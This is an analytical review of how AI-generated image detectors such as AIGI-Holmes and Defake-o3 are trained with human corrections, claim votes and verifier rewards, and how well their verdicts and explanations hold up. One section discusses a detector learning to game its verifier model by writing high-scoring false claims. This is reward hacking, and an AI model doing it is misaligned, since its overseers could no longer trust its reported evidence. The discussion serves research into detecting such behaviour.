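All four judges rated the explanations higher after DPO, by 0.04 to 0.10 points. These judges also wrote the SFT explanations and the verdict-contrast pairs, so they may overlook the same flaws as the detector. Qwen2VL-72B and InternVL2.5-78B gave their own explanations the lowest ratings, so the judges did not simply favour their own writing. However, Zhou and colleagues found that these two judges' scores correlated strongly, possibly because both models build on the same language model, so the four ratings are not independent.

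The scoring prompt has a place for the reference text, with a warning that this text may not be entirely correct. If the researchers included the reference text in this test, the judges' scores also partly reflect similarity to DeepSeek-V3's texts.

### What people preferred

The human votes are the best evidence that the explanations improved, because they do not depend on the reference texts or the judge models. Zhou and colleagues apparently divided the Elo ratings by 100, since their procedure starts every model at 1,000 points and the seven published ratings average 10.0. The gain from 10.670 to 11.420 is therefore a lead of 75 points, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 61%.

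In direct comparisons, people preferred the post-DPO explanation 75 times and the pre-DPO explanation 58 times, a 56% win rate for the post-DPO explanations. If the votes were independent, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in six.

Comparisons with the five general-purpose models add some evidence:

| Opponent | Before DPO: won–lost | After DPO: won–lost |
|---|---|---|
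| GPT-4o | 40–33 (55%) | 75–16 (82%) |
| Pixtral-124B | 65–33 (66%) | 75–44 (63%) |
| InternVL2-76B | 56–43 (57%) | 61–39 (61%) |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 82–17 (83%) | 84–25 (77%) |
| Qwen2VL-72B | 74–23 (76%) | 82–12 (87%) |
| All five | 317–149 (68%) | 377–136 (73%) |

The win rate rose against three opponents and fell against two. Much of the overall gain comes from the comparison with GPT-4o. The votes suggest a modest improvement but don't firmly establish one. All 100 images were AI-generated, so nobody voted on the reasons AIGI-Holmes gives for calling a photograph real. Zhou and colleagues do not report how many people voted or whether any were authors.

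The researchers used the annotation prompt to get explanations from the general models. This prompt gave GPT-4o the right answer but also steered it towards stock reasons. With a better prompt, GPT-4o might have done better in the comparison.

Zhou and colleagues print outputs from before and after DPO for three pictures, and the results seem mixed. For a kitchen, the SFT model listed eight general faults, such as blurred edges and overly uniform colours. After DPO, the detector pointed to unreadable writing in three particular places, which is much easier to check. For two boys with laptops on a couch, it gave nine reasons after DPO instead of six, and they still included overly perfect faces and unnaturally smooth textures.

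The third picture shows a bookshelf. Pixtral-124B's output describes a dog-shaped shadow, which would be an obvious flaw. There is no mention of a dog in AIGI-Holmes's output before or after DPO. The output after DPO includes general criticism of the shadows' direction, intensity and perspective.

The new explanations of the kitchen and the bookshelf also begin much like the answers in the prompts for pictures with known defects. The bookshelf explanation, for example, opens with the claim that the image "violates optics common sense", a phrase from one of these prompts. DPO may have partly replaced one general template with several narrower ones. That would still help readers if the detector used the right template for each picture.

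### Accuracy with and without DPO

Zhou and colleagues also measured how often the detector's verdicts were right. In one experiment, they trained it only on images from the generator ProGAN and tested it on 16 sets of images, most of them from other generators. In another, they trained it on their full training data and tested it on images from ten recent generators.

| Version of the detector | 16 test sets: before → after DPO | Recent generators: before → after DPO |
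|---|---|---|
| No visual pre-training | 83.3% → 84.8% | 90.1% → 92.3% |
| Visual pre-training | 86.8% → 87.4% | 97.2% → 97.6% |
| Visual pre-training and combined verdict | 90.8% → 93.2% | 98.9% → 99.2% |

DPO raised accuracy in all six comparisons, by 0.3 to 2.4 percentage points. Visual pre-training had a much larger effect than DPO on recent generators, adding 7.1 points when DPO wasn't used.

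Some of the gains from DPO are too small to interpret, because Zhou and colleagues report no repeated training runs that would show the normal variation between runs. The starting accuracy is also uncertain, with conflicting figures of 97.2% and 98.2%. If the supplement's 98.2% is correct, DPO lowered accuracy on recent generators to 97.6% in the version without the combined verdict.

Where DPO improved accuracy, the verdict-contrast pairs are the most likely reason, because their loss directly rewards the correct verdict. Annotator models wrote both texts in these pairs, so a gain in accuracy is weak evidence that human corrections improved the detector's perception.

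### How classifiers can overturn the language model

The final verdict does not come from the language model alone. AIGI-Holmes adds the scores of the two classifiers from visual pre-training to those of the language model. For each possible verdict $k$, "real" or "fake", the new score is

$$\text{logit}_{\text{new}}(k) = 1 \cdot \text{logit}_{\text{language}}(k) + 1 \cdot \text{logit}_{\text{CLIP}}(k) + 0.2 \cdot \text{logit}_{\text{pixel}}(k)$$

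A logit is a raw score before its conversion into a probability, and the difference between the logits for "fake" and "real" is the log-odds of "fake". Suppose the language model thinks a picture is probably real, while both classifiers point to "fake":

| Component | Probability of "fake" | Log-odds | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0.20 | −1.39 | 1 | −1.39 |
| CLIP classifier | 0.90 | 2.20 | 1 | 2.20 |
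| Pixel classifier | 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.2 | 0.59 |
| Combined | 0.80 | 1.40 | – | 1.40 |

The verdict changes from "real" to "fake". In this example, the CLIP classifier alone would have been enough to change it. The pixel classifier has a low weight, so it could overturn the language model's verdict by itself only if it gave "fake" a probability above 99.9%.

Zhou and colleagues do not specify whether the language model continues from its own verdict or from the combined one. If it continues from the combined verdict, it has to explain why the picture is fake after giving that answer a probability of only 0.20, much like an annotator asked to justify a verdict they were given. If it continues from its own verdict, the explanation will support "real" while the system reports "fake".

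Such cases are not rare. On the 16 test sets, the combined scoring raised accuracy after DPO from 87.4% to 93.2%, so it must have changed at least 5.8% of the verdicts on average. It can therefore widen the faithfulness gap while improving accuracy. Corrections cannot repair the mismatch because they leave the classifiers' scores unchanged.

### How much credit the corrections deserve

The corrections that people prompted make up only 2.9% of the preference pairs if there were 65,000 verdict-contrast pairs, or 4.1% if there were 45,000. With eight pairs per update, the model trains on one of these corrections about every three or four updates.

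The corrections' small share does not prove that they have little effect. Yu and colleagues reduced false statements with only 1,400 corrections. DPO also gives less weight to pairs the model has already learned. The texts in a verdict-contrast pair differ almost completely, so the model may separate them quickly. If the margin for such a pair reaches 50, the factor that scales its gradient drops to 0.007. For a correction pair with a margin of 5, the factor is still 0.38, more than 50 times as large. The corrections could therefore have more influence late in training than their number suggests.

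Only further training runs could settle this, and Zhou and colleagues report none that isolates the corrections. At least four other causes could account for some of the improvement in the explanations:

| Possible cause | Training run that would test it |
|---|---|
| The verdict-contrast pairs | DPO on these pairs alone |
| DeepSeek-V3's style | DPO on explanations that DeepSeek-V3 rewrote without any suggestions |
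| Suggestions from models instead of people | DPO on each half of the corrections separately |
| The corrected texts as good examples | SFT on the corrected texts, without the rejected ones |

The last of these runs would be especially useful. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning worked as well as preference training. If the same were true here, developers would still have a reason to collect corrections but less reason to use DPO.

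The results support the claim that the wording gap narrowed, since the overlap scores rose and people somewhat preferred the new explanations. But the authors helped write the suggestions, so "human reasoning" here largely means the judgement of five people who knew the project's aims. A different group might have flagged other faults or preferred other reasons.

The evidence that the perception gap narrowed is much weaker. Since the visual components were frozen, any gain would have to come from the language model using their output better. The kitchen example is consistent with that, but the detector could also have learned that remarks about unreadable text are a safe choice for images of kitchens. An intervention test on the writing in the image would help distinguish these explanations.

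### Tests by other researchers

*REVEAL* provides the nearest thing to a replication, although it tests only the verdicts of AIGI-Holmes in detail. Its figures for two generators that Zhou and colleagues also used are far lower than theirs:

| Images from | AIGI-Holmes in its authors' test | AIGI-Holmes in *REVEAL* | UnivFD in *REVEAL* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 99.4% | 82.14% | 84.45% |
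| FLUX | 98.7% | 79.35% | 84.55% |

AIGI-Holmes did even worse on images from newer generators, with 76.41% on FLUX2, 75.43% on Qwen-Image and 69.47% on Z-Image. It averaged 79.32% over all six test sets. UnivFD, an older CLIP-based detector that outputs only a label, averaged 82.03%, and the new detector that *REVEAL* introduces averaged 92.35%.

This does not show that the original figures were wrong. *REVEAL* states that its authors retrained the competing detectors on the *REVEAL* data, but its list of these detectors omits AIGI-Holmes. If they retrained AIGI-Holmes too, the results are for the same design trained on different data, possibly without any corrections. They also had an interest in showing that their own detector was better.

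The original test may have been fairly easy, however, because all its real photographs came from COCO, a widely used collection that also supplied real photographs for training. When Zhou and colleagues tried AIGI-Holmes on other researchers' test sets, it scored 82.4% on LOKI and 75.9% on Chameleon. That was better than the two strongest competing detectors they tested, but well below 99.2%.

Opinions of the explanations are less favourable. *REVEAL* calls those in the AIGI-Holmes dataset generic, and reports a study in which people preferred its own detector's explanations to those of earlier methods by 26%. In *Defake-o3*, Deng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) accept that DPO suppresses poor explanations in AIGI-Holmes, but consider the results coarse because they do not mark where the flaws are. Neither they nor Narang and colleagues, who list the AIGI-Holmes dataset among earlier collections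 of explanations, tested the system.

*Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) uses the test images as a benchmark for detectors. None of these studies compares AIGI-Holmes before and after DPO, so the evidence on what its corrections achieved still comes only from the team that made them.

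## Supervising the evidence or the decision instead of the wording

Some researchers collect human judgements of individual claims, because correction pairs don't mark which claim a reviewer objected to. Others train the model's decision to depend on the evidence people point to or the evidence in the model's explanation, because correction pairs don't directly train it to depend on the right evidence.

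### Votes on single claims

Defake-o3, which Deng and colleagues presented in August 2026, gives its evidence as a list. One item is a general remark about the picture, and each of the others is a box around a small area with a sentence about what is wrong there.

The GroundFake training data contains 8,000 photographs and 8,000 AI-generated images. The researchers matched the two halves in file format, shape, subject and aesthetic quality, so that a detector could not succeed by learning, for example, that square pictures are usually fake. They also generated 1,500 of the fakes to look like imperfect photographs, with motion blur or too little light.

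The candidate claims come from label-conditioned annotation, in which Gemini 3 Pro received each image with its correct label and proposed an average of 2.4 boxed flaws per fake image, or about 19,000 in total. Three annotators from a group of six then voted on each claim, accepting it only if the text matched the contents of the box and the flaw was specific to AI generation. "The skin is too smooth" is not specific enough even when it is true, because retouched photographs often have smooth skin.

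To catch careless voting, the researchers mixed in claims about real photographs and deliberately made up some of those claims. Annotators who accepted more than 5% of the made-up claims in a batch had to redo the batch.

A majority of the three annotators accepted 74.99% of Gemini's claims. All three agreed on 89.43% of claims, compared with the 44% expected if each had accepted 75% at random. The rejected claims include true ones that were too general, so the rejection rate does not measure hallucination alone. It still shows that label-conditioned annotation by a recent model needs a lot of filtering.

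Removing a rejected claim can leave traces of it in the step-by-step reasoning that Gemini also wrote. Gemini 3 Flash therefore rewrote the reasoning to fit the accepted claims. It had the picture as input, unlike the model that rewrote explanations for AIGI-Holmes.

### From votes to a reward

Deng and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on the filtered examples, which taught it to enlarge suspicious areas before answering. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the detector writes new claims that nobody has voted on. To score these, the researchers trained a second copy of the same base model as a verifier. Its input is the picture, the enlarged area, the box and the claim, and its output is a score $s$ between 0 and 1. If $m$ of the three annotators accepted a claim, the loss is

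$$\mathcal{L} = -\tfrac{m}{3}\log s - \big(1-\tfrac{m}{3}\big)\log(1-s)$$

This loss is lowest at $s = m/3$, so a claim that two of three people accepted trains the verifier towards 0.67. The verifier therefore learns to be less certain where people disagree.

Each claim then has a value $v$. It is −1 if $s$ is below 0.5, and $2s-1$ otherwise. The verifier's part of the reward, $V$, is the sum of all the negative values, plus the highest positive value, plus half the second highest. When the detector answers "fake" in the correct format, the whole reward is

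$$R = C + \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{IoU} + \text{BLEU}) + \tfrac{1}{2}V$$

$C$ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. IoU, or intersection over union, is the area shared by the detector's boxes and the reference boxes, divided by the total area they cover together. BLEU compares the wording with the accepted claims. IoU and BLEU are both 0 if the picture is actually real. An answer of "real" earns only $C$, and an answer in the wrong format earns −1.

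Suppose the detector correctly calls a street scene fake and makes four claims:

| Claim | Verifier score | Value | Contribution to $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lettering on the shop sign is garbled | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The lamp post's shadow falls towards the sun | 0.80 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| The bicycle has no pedals | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0 |
| The man's left hand has six fingers | 0.20 | −1 | −1 |

$V$ is 0.2. With an IoU of 0.4 and a BLEU score of 0.2, the reward is $1 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.4$. Without the claim about the hand, the reward would be 1.9 for the same IoU and BLEU score. The remark about the bicycle adds nothing to $V$, so the reward gives the detector little incentive to pad its list with doubtful flaws.

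For each picture, the detector writes 16 answers, and training makes those with above-average rewards more probable. This can discourage guessing. After SFT, the earlier detector that could not make out fingers mentioned extra ones 30% of the time, the same rate at which they appeared in fake images. Suppose the verifier scores a true claim about fingers at 0.9 and a false one below 0.5. If it is the only claim, a blind guess changes the reward by an average of $0.3 \times 0.4 - 0.7 \times 0.5 = -0.23$, ignoring the matching terms. The detector should therefore mention fingers only if the claim has at least a 56% chance of being true. Its explanations would contain fewer false claims, but it would also stop mentioning extra fingers that were really there.

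### How well Defake-o3 works

Deng and colleagues tested verdicts on GroundFake, on FakeFrontier (their own collection of images from ten recent generators), and on three test sets by other teams. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Detector | GroundFake | FakeFrontier | AIGI-Now | EvalGEN | MNW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defake-o3 | 99.2 | 92.3 | 91.8 | 98.7 | 88.7 |
| FakeVLM | 85.7 | 71.1 | 86.0 | 96.7 | 84.2 |
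| FakeShield | 49.4 | 61.3 | 83.1 | 95.1 | 50.7 |
| CNNSpot (label only) | 97.6 | 65.0 | 77.3 | 76.6 | 64.4 |
| AIDE (label only) | 92.4 | 62.9 | 84.7 | 70.5 | 77.1 |

Defake-o3 came first on every set, but its lead over FakeVLM was 21 points on FakeFrontier and only 2 to 6 points on the other teams' sets. The researchers retrained the label-only detectors on GroundFake but used FakeVLM and FakeShield as released, so the comparison with other explaining detectors also reflects different training data. They did not include AIGI-Holmes, so there is no direct comparison between votes and corrections.

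The most useful result for judging human feedback comes from training with and without the claims that annotators had rejected:

| Training | Photographs judged correctly | Fakes judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, all of Gemini's claims | 83.6% | 91.6% |
| SFT, rejected claims removed | 88.3% | 90.4% |
| SFT, rejected claims removed, then reinforcement learning | 90.2% | 94.5% |

With the rejected claims removed, the detector wrongly labelled 94 fewer of FakeFrontier's 2,000 photographs as fake. This makes sense, because a model that learns to treat smooth skin as proof of AI generation will also label retouched photographs as fake. The paper reports only one run of each version, so some of the difference may be due to chance. Even so, the result is better evidence than any for AIGI-Holmes that human judgements of reasons can improve verdicts.

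Zooming seems to help as well. On FakeFrontier, a version that reasoned in text without enlarging anything reached 91.0%, and one that gave its evidence and verdict without reasoning first reached 81.6%. Defake-o3 is slower, however, handling 2.6 images a second on eight processors, compared with 10.7 for the version without reasoning.

Three judge models rated the claims for 200 fake images, and Defake-o3 scored far above FakeVLM and FakeShield with all three. The judges recognised only 24%, 35% and 7% of the fakes from the images alone, but answered "fake" in 64%, 59% and 82% of cases after seeing one of Defake-o3's claims. Since every image was fake, even a false claim counts as a success if it leads the judge to answer "fake". The success rate also depended on the prompt, falling from 88% to 28% with the largest Qwen judge when the prompt warned that the evidence might mislead.

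Some stock reasons also remained. In four of the six additional examples that Deng and colleagues print, Defake-o3's general remark describes the picture as "hyper-realistic" and "overly smooth". Annotators did not vote on the general remarks, and the verifier does not score them. The boxed claims are much more specific. One is that a metal hook holding up a birdcage has no proper attachment point.

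### What votes and edits teach

A vote takes less work than an edit because the annotator doesn't have to write anything. It also doesn't change the style, so the detector cannot score better just by imitating the annotator's prose. Edits are better when the draft leaves something out.

| Fault in the explanation | What a vote provides | What an edit can provide |
|---|---|---|
| A false claim | A rejection of that claim | A deletion or a true replacement |
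| A true but general claim | A rejection, if the rules require specific evidence | A deletion, if the reviewer objects to it |
| A missing flaw | Nothing | A description of the flaw |

In an AIGI-Holmes example, a reviewer looking at a picture of two people doing yoga noticed an extra leg that the detector had not mentioned. Voters could not have pointed it out, because they judge only the claims they are shown. Defake-o3's reward can even discourage the model from reporting such a flaw. If Gemini's reference boxes omit the leg, drawing a box around it lowers the IoU, although the verifier may reward the claim.

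Votes are easier to reuse, however, because a verifier trained on them can score any number of new claims, while a correction pair describes faults in one explanation. Developers could collect both by asking annotators to vote on each claim and then list any flaw the detector missed.

### Can a detector game its verifier?

Reinforcement learning rewards any claim the verifier scores highly, even a false one. If the verifier gave 0.95 to "the logo is distorted" whenever a logo was too small to read, the detector could learn to write this about every distant car. The verifier learned mainly from Gemini's claims, so its scores may be less reliable for new kinds of claim that the detector learns to make. The detector and verifier also share a base model, so they could miss the same flaws.

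Deng and colleagues built in some protection. The penalty for rejected claims and the limit on rewards for accepted ones discourage long lists, and the matching terms tie the detector to claims that people accepted. But they removed the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, which is another common safeguard. Varying the verifier's share of the evidence reward gave these results on GroundFake:

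| Verifier's share | Correct verdicts | IoU with reference boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 97.2% | 0.241 |
| 0% | 98.6% | 0.252 |
| 25% | 96.2% | 0.318 |
| 50% | 99.2% | 0.311 |
| 75% | 91.0% | 0.260 |
| 100% | 98.4% | 0.195 |

With the verifier alone, the detector's boxes matched the reference boxes less well than before reinforcement learning. This is consistent with the detector gaming the verifier, although it may also have found real flaws that Gemini had missed. The verdicts rise and fall without a pattern, which suggests that single runs vary a lot.

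Human votes on the finished detector's claims would show whether it had learned to exploit the verifier. That would be the case if the average verifier score rose during training while the share of claims that people accept fell.

### Evidence from specialised models

Developers can also try to replace human judgements with measurements. For *REVEAL*, eight small models examined each training image for particular signs, such as unusual frequencies, pixel noise or inconsistent shadows. A large multimodal model combined their outputs into step-by-step reasoning that ends in a verdict. The detector learned from these texts and from a reward that gives 80% of its weight to the verdict and 20% to a general-purpose judge model's rating of the reasoning.

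This method addresses the hidden-signal gap by including signals that people cannot see in the explanation. But the eight small models do not run when the finished detector examines a picture, so a sentence about unusual frequencies comes from the language model alone, and a reader would need separate software to check it. The small models were also not very reliable. The best one classified 65.48% of images correctly, and a majority vote of all eight reached 78.35%.

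The benefit of rewarding the reasoning is hard to judge. The paper compares 91.56% accuracy for standard reinforcement learning with 95.31% for its own reward, but its other results suggest that this comparison mixes two base models. The 95.31% is for LLaVA-1.5-13B, while the starting accuracy of 85.73% is for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. With Qwen, the smaller model, the new reward reached 92.19%, so the real gain may be only 0.6 percentage points.

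### Penalising the wrong evidence

Neither votes nor expert models ensure that the verdict depends on the stated evidence. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, trained the decision directly, using small classifiers that wrote no explanations. A person marks parts of the input that should not matter, and training penalises the model if its output is sensitive to them. For one image, the loss is

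$$L = -\log \hat{y}_{\text{correct}} + \lambda \sum_d \Big(A_d\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_d} \sum_k \log \hat{y}_k\Big)^2$$

plus a standard penalty on large parameters. Here $\hat{y}_k$ is the probability of class $k$, $x_d$ is the brightness of pixel $d$, and $A_d$ is 1 for a marked pixel and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much the output changes if the pixel becomes slightly brighter. With $\lambda = 1000$, the value used in most of the experiments, a derivative of 0.02 at one marked pixel adds 0.4 to the loss.

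Ross and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In the training images, the shade of the square indicated the digit, but in the test images it was random. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images but 55% on the test images, because it had learned to rely on the square. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about the 96% that the same network reached on digits without squares.

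A detector could benefit in the same way if, for instance, all its fake training images had a watermark in one corner. But a mask only specifies where the model should not look. If pixel traces cover the whole picture, including the six-fingered hand, no mask can exclude them all without also excluding the fingers. Ross and colleagues also point out that these derivatives can be close to zero when a model is very confident, even at pixels that matter.

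### Training on human attention

*Taking a HINT* (Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, 2019) introduces HINT, a method for training models that answer questions about pictures. HINT uses human attention maps to specify which parts of a picture a model should rely on. The maps, which covered only about 6% of the dataset, came from an earlier study in which people sharpened parts of a blurred picture until they could answer a question about it.

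HINT measures the importance $\alpha$ of each region by how strongly the score of the correct answer responds to changes in that region's features. It then looks for pairs of regions that the model and people rank in opposite orders, and adds the difference in importance to the loss:

$$L = \sum_{(r',r)} |\alpha_{r'} - \alpha_r| + \lambda L_{\text{answer}}$$

Suppose the question is what colour the bananas are. If the bananas have an importance of 0.1 and the market stall behind them 0.3, this pair adds 0.2 to the loss. $L_{\text{answer}}$ is the ordinary loss for the answer.

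The researchers tested HINT on VQA-CP, in which the common answers differ between training and testing. For example, "tennis" might be the most common answer to questions about sport in training, and "volleyball" in the test. A model that relies on the question alone will therefore do badly. HINT raised accuracy from 39.49% to 46.73%. The rank correlation between the model's importance scores and the human maps rose from −0.09 to 0.18, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

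Training the model's internal attention weights on the same maps did not help, leaving accuracy at 39.37%. Selvaraju and colleagues explain that later parts of a model can ignore the regions it attends to. They then covered regions one at a time to measure each one's effect on the answer. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the importance scores but only 0.10 with the attention weights.

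People also trusted the HINT-trained model more than the original. In a study of picture captions, they found its heat maps more reasonable in 49.9% of comparisons and the original model's in 33.1%. HINT thus seemed to make models more accurate and more like people in which parts of a picture they relied on.

### Random guidance worked just as well

In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) repeated the experiment with misleading maps. One version inverted the human maps, so the model learned to look at irrelevant regions. Others used random maps, including some that changed with every pass through the data. The researchers also tested SCR, a similar method that used regions from people's written explanations.

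| Guidance | HINT: accuracy on VQA-CP | SCR: accuracy on VQA-CP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Human | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant regions | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random regions | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| New random regions on each pass | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The content of the guidance made no measurable difference to accuracy. Shrestha and colleagues argue that the extra loss disrupted what the model had learned about which answers were common. "No" was more common than "yes" in the training data but less common in the test data, so relying less on the training frequencies improved the score. With HINT, accuracy rose from 41.1% to 65.2% on yes/no questions but only from 12.0% to 13.8% on questions about numbers.

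They confirmed this with a method that uses no maps. It adds a loss that pushes the score of every possible answer, right or wrong, towards zero. Applying this loss to 1% of the training data raised accuracy to 48.9%.

The regions that most influenced HINT models matched human judgments more closely when the models were trained on human maps than on irrelevant or random ones. Still, only 29.76% of the correct answers from models trained on human maps depended most on one of the three regions that people considered most relevant. The human maps therefore slightly improved grounding, but that improvement did not produce the gain in accuracy.

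The maps may have been part of the problem. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) argues that many training and test questions lacked the visual information needed to answer them, which could hide the benefits of good guidance. On another dataset, matching regions by position marked an average of 5.4 objects as relevant to a question, although only 2.6 were. If more than half of the marked objects are irrelevant, good guidance is harder to distinguish from bad. The idea is therefore worth testing again with better data, but the original gain in accuracy is still not evidence of better grounding.

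Corrections need the same kind of control. Developers could train a second detector on shuffled corrections, pairing each original explanation with a correction written for a different fake image. If its verdicts improved as much as the first detector's, the content of the corrections would not explain the gain. Where reviewers delete false claims, a better control would delete the same number of claims at random. Only a larger improvement from the reviewers' deletions would show that their judgement mattered.

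### Ranking explanations by what influenced the answer

DPO can also be used without human judgements of the text. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, built preference pairs by measuring whether the same words in a question influenced both the answer and the explanation. They studied language models answering text-only multiple-choice questions.

For each question, the model gives an answer and then writes five explanations. An attribution method assigns every word of the question a number for its influence on the probability of the answer, and does the same for each explanation. One of the methods, LIME, hides different sets of words 500 times and estimates each word's effect from the changes in probability. The researchers then compare the two rankings of the words by Spearman's correlation:

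$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

Here $m$ is the number of words and $d_i$ is the difference between word $i$'s two ranks. Suppose the four words "sails", "filled", "ship" and "sea" rank 1, 2, 3 and 4 for the answer "windy". If their ranks for an explanation are 1, 2, 4 and 3, that explanation scores 0.8. If their ranks are 3, 4, 1 and 2, it scores −0.6. The highest-scoring of the five explanations becomes the chosen answer, and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected answer.

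Admoni and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on the chosen explanations alone. That is one of the comparisons missing for AIGI-Holmes. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on questions about common sense:

| Training | Average correlation | Lowest of five explanations | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.182 | 0.050 | 70.3% |
| SFT on the chosen explanations | 0.107 | −0.035 | 71.5% |
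| DPO on chosen and rejected explanations | 0.206 | 0.079 | 69.7% |

SFT made the agreement much worse, while DPO improved it slightly, so the rejected texts clearly mattered here. But Yang and colleagues found that plain fine-tuning worked about as well as preference training for corrections of image descriptions. The results may differ because a correction often contains visible improvements that a model can imitate, whereas two of a model's own explanations can look equally good and differ only in what influenced them.

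The gain from DPO is small, and agreement remains low. Part of the gain may also come from changes to the answers rather than the explanations. With Llama 3.2 3B, average agreement rose from 0.225 to 0.247 when the trained model both answered and explained, but only to 0.227 when the original model gave the answers and the trained one explained them. With Llama 3.1 8B, the average was still 0.202 when the original model gave the answers. A test on Qwen2.5-7B showed almost no benefit, as the lowest score rose from 0.1083 to 0.1087 and the median fell from 0.242 to 0.232.

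A human reviewer would not have noticed any of this. Three people rated 80 explanations for plausibility on a scale from 1 to 3, and the average was 2.92 without DPO and 2.88 with it. The method therefore targets a property that people cannot directly improve by correcting explanations.

### Are the attributions reliable?

The training signal is only as good as the attribution method. Admoni and colleagues compared LIME with layer integrated gradients, which adds up a model's sensitivity to each word along a path from a blank input to the real one. Over more than 10,000 questions, the two methods picked the same best explanation about 20% of the time, and their agreement on the top three was about 60%. Two random rankings of five explanations would produce the same figures, although the paper calls the agreement moderate. The choice of the most faithful explanation therefore seems to depend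 almost entirely on the method.

Training on one method's rankings also did little to improve scores from the other. When Admoni and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with integrated gradients and measured the result with LIME, the average correlation on the same kind of questions stayed at 0.177. They argue that the model did not merely exploit noise in one method, because cosine similarity, a second measure of agreement, improved without being part of the training. But cosine similarity is calculated from the same attribution numbers, so if LIME misjudges which words matter, the error affects both measures.

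This method would also share a weakness of heat maps if it were applied to regions of an image. If a person and the model agreed that a hand mattered, that would not show whether the model based its verdict on the fingers or on pixel traces in the same region.

### Making the verdict follow the explanation

A more direct approach is to change the explanation and train the verdict to change with it. *VeriSpoof* (Xiao and Dang, November 2026) does this for fake speech. Its detector describes the recording, lists the times at which it contains synthetic speech, and then gives a verdict. The researchers can check most of these statements against acoustic measurements and labels that mark the synthetic parts.

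Xiao and Dang reversed the statement about synthetic speech in 20% of the training explanations, replacing a time span with "none" or "none" with a time span. In these examples, they trained the detector only on the verdict that came after the explanation. When they later reversed the statement in wording the detector had not seen in training, the verdict matched the reversed statement in 99.5% of cases, compared with 73.8% without this training. When they contradicted statements that should not affect the verdict, such as those about background noise, it never changed.

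Writing the explanation first also helped with difficult recordings. On real speech with small synthetic insertions, the detector caught 78.4% of fakes when it answered immediately and 99.6% when it first listed the synthetic parts.

The high agreement is partly built in, because the training defines a recording as fake whenever the explanation lists at least one synthetic part. The verdict therefore mostly repeats the explanation, and the result depends on whether the explanation is true. On recordings with one or a few synthetic parts, the stated times had an IoU of about 0.6 with the real ones. With many short parts, the IoU fell to between 0.25 and 0.31. The detector can also give a verdict without an explanation, and an explanation written afterwards may not account for that verdict. In one test set, a version of the detector trained on more data gave the same verdict immediately and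 after reasoning on only 50.4% of recordings.

An image detector could learn the same way from photographs in which an AI tool had changed one area, since the developers would know where the change was. For entirely AI-generated pictures, they would still need people to find the visible flaws.
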